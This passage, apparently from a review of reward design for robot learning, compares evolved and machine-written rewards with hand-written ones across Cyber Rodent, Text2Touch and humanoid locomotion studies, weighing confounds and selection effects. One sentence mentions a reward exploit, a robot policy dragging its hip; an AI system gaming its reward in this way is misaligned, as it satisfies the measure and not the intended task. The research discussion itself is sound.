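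The Fetch trials show that a policy trained with a found reward can work on a real robot, but they didn't include the hand-tuned policy. The found and human-designed rewards were compared only in simulation, and that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because AutoRL had also tuned the networks.

### Robots that learn from an evolved reward

In DrEureka and AutoRL, the robots ran policies that were already trained. The Cyber Rodent experiments in Japan transferred the reward itself to real robots, which then learned from it. These 22-centimetre wheeled robots recharge by finding battery packs and can exchange "genes" over an infrared link.

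*Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (Elfwing, 2007) describes two experiments that tested evolved rewards on real robots. In both, evolution in a simulator selected potential-based shaping rewards together with settings of the learning algorithm, such as how much it explores. The researchers then copied these rewards and settings to real Cyber Rodents, which learned new policies. In the first experiment, two robots learned to forage and to mate, meaning to approach each other and exchange genes. They learned about as well as simulated robots under the same conditions. The second experiment involved only foraging and found no significant difference between learning on the robot and in simulation. It was later published in *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2008).

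Potential-based shaping is especially suitable for transfer between simulators and robots. The 1999 theorem holds under any laws of motion, so a potential evolved under the wrong physics doesn't change which policy is best in the real world. At worst it slows learning, whereas other bonuses can change the best policy.

The experiments don't show how much of the success came from the reward, because the learning settings were transferred to the real robots along with it. Eriksson, Capi and Doya (2003) had found that settings evolved in simulation help real Cyber Rodents learn, even without an evolved reward. In the first of Elfwing's experiments, evolution also shaped how the robots switched between foraging and mating. Elfwing's summary mentions no comparison with a hand-written shaping reward on the real robots.

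Rewards can also be found without a simulator. Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, evolved rewards on three physical robots in a 5-by-6-metre enclosure with battery packs and four obstacles. People fixed the rewards for recharging, mating and avoiding collisions. Evolution found extra rewards for seeing a battery pack or another robot, which encouraged the robots to approach them. All three robots were foraging after about 130 minutes.

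The fixed rewards, which people had specified, acted as constraints on learning. The evolved reward was a useful addition to them but couldn't replace them, because a robot that maximised only its evolved reward just wandered around.

### Hardware tests from 2025 and 2026

*Text2Touch* (2025) comes closer than DrEureka to comparing rewards alone, because its language model designs only the reward. The robot hand must rotate an object it is holding, using touch sensors. A teacher policy learns in simulation, and a student policy learns from the teacher and then runs on the real hand. The researchers report that the machine-written rewards outperformed human baselines on the real robot. They tested fewer hand orientations to leave time for testing more of the machine-written rewards on hardware. As with DrEureka's 16 designs, the best of several candidates will look better than a typical one.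 The researchers leave open whether the result extends to other tasks and sensors.

*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) tests rewards on real data without training a policy. People remotely controlled a mobile robot with arms through three tasks, including picking up a cube, and recorded both successful and failed attempts. The researchers then checked whether reward functions gave the successes a higher average reward than the failures. A reward function scores 100% if it always does this and 50% if it does no better than guessing. Rewards that a language model wrote in a single try averaged 53.9%, while rewards from the researchers' own system averaged 96.5%.

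The low figure for ordinary first attempts contrasts with the result in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, where nearly all of Claude Opus 5's rewards ranked an expert policy above a random one. A person's failed attempt is much closer to success than random movement is, so ranking it correctly is harder, and the language models may also differ in ability. Machines wrote both sets of rewards in *Causal Reward World Models*, so the experiment doesn't compare them with rewards written by a human expert. It also can't reveal exploits like the Go1's dragging hip, because people controlling a robot by hand would have no reason to produce them.

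Human-written rewards for robots have changed too. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) notes that rewards for humanoid robots often have more than 20 terms. Its researchers add a term only when they find it necessary, and their policies still transferred to real humanoids. Pushing the simulated robots during training made the transfer more reliable. A short human-written reward like this, used with the same randomised physics, would be a stronger baseline for a machine-designed reward than the 12-term one that DrEureka was compared with.
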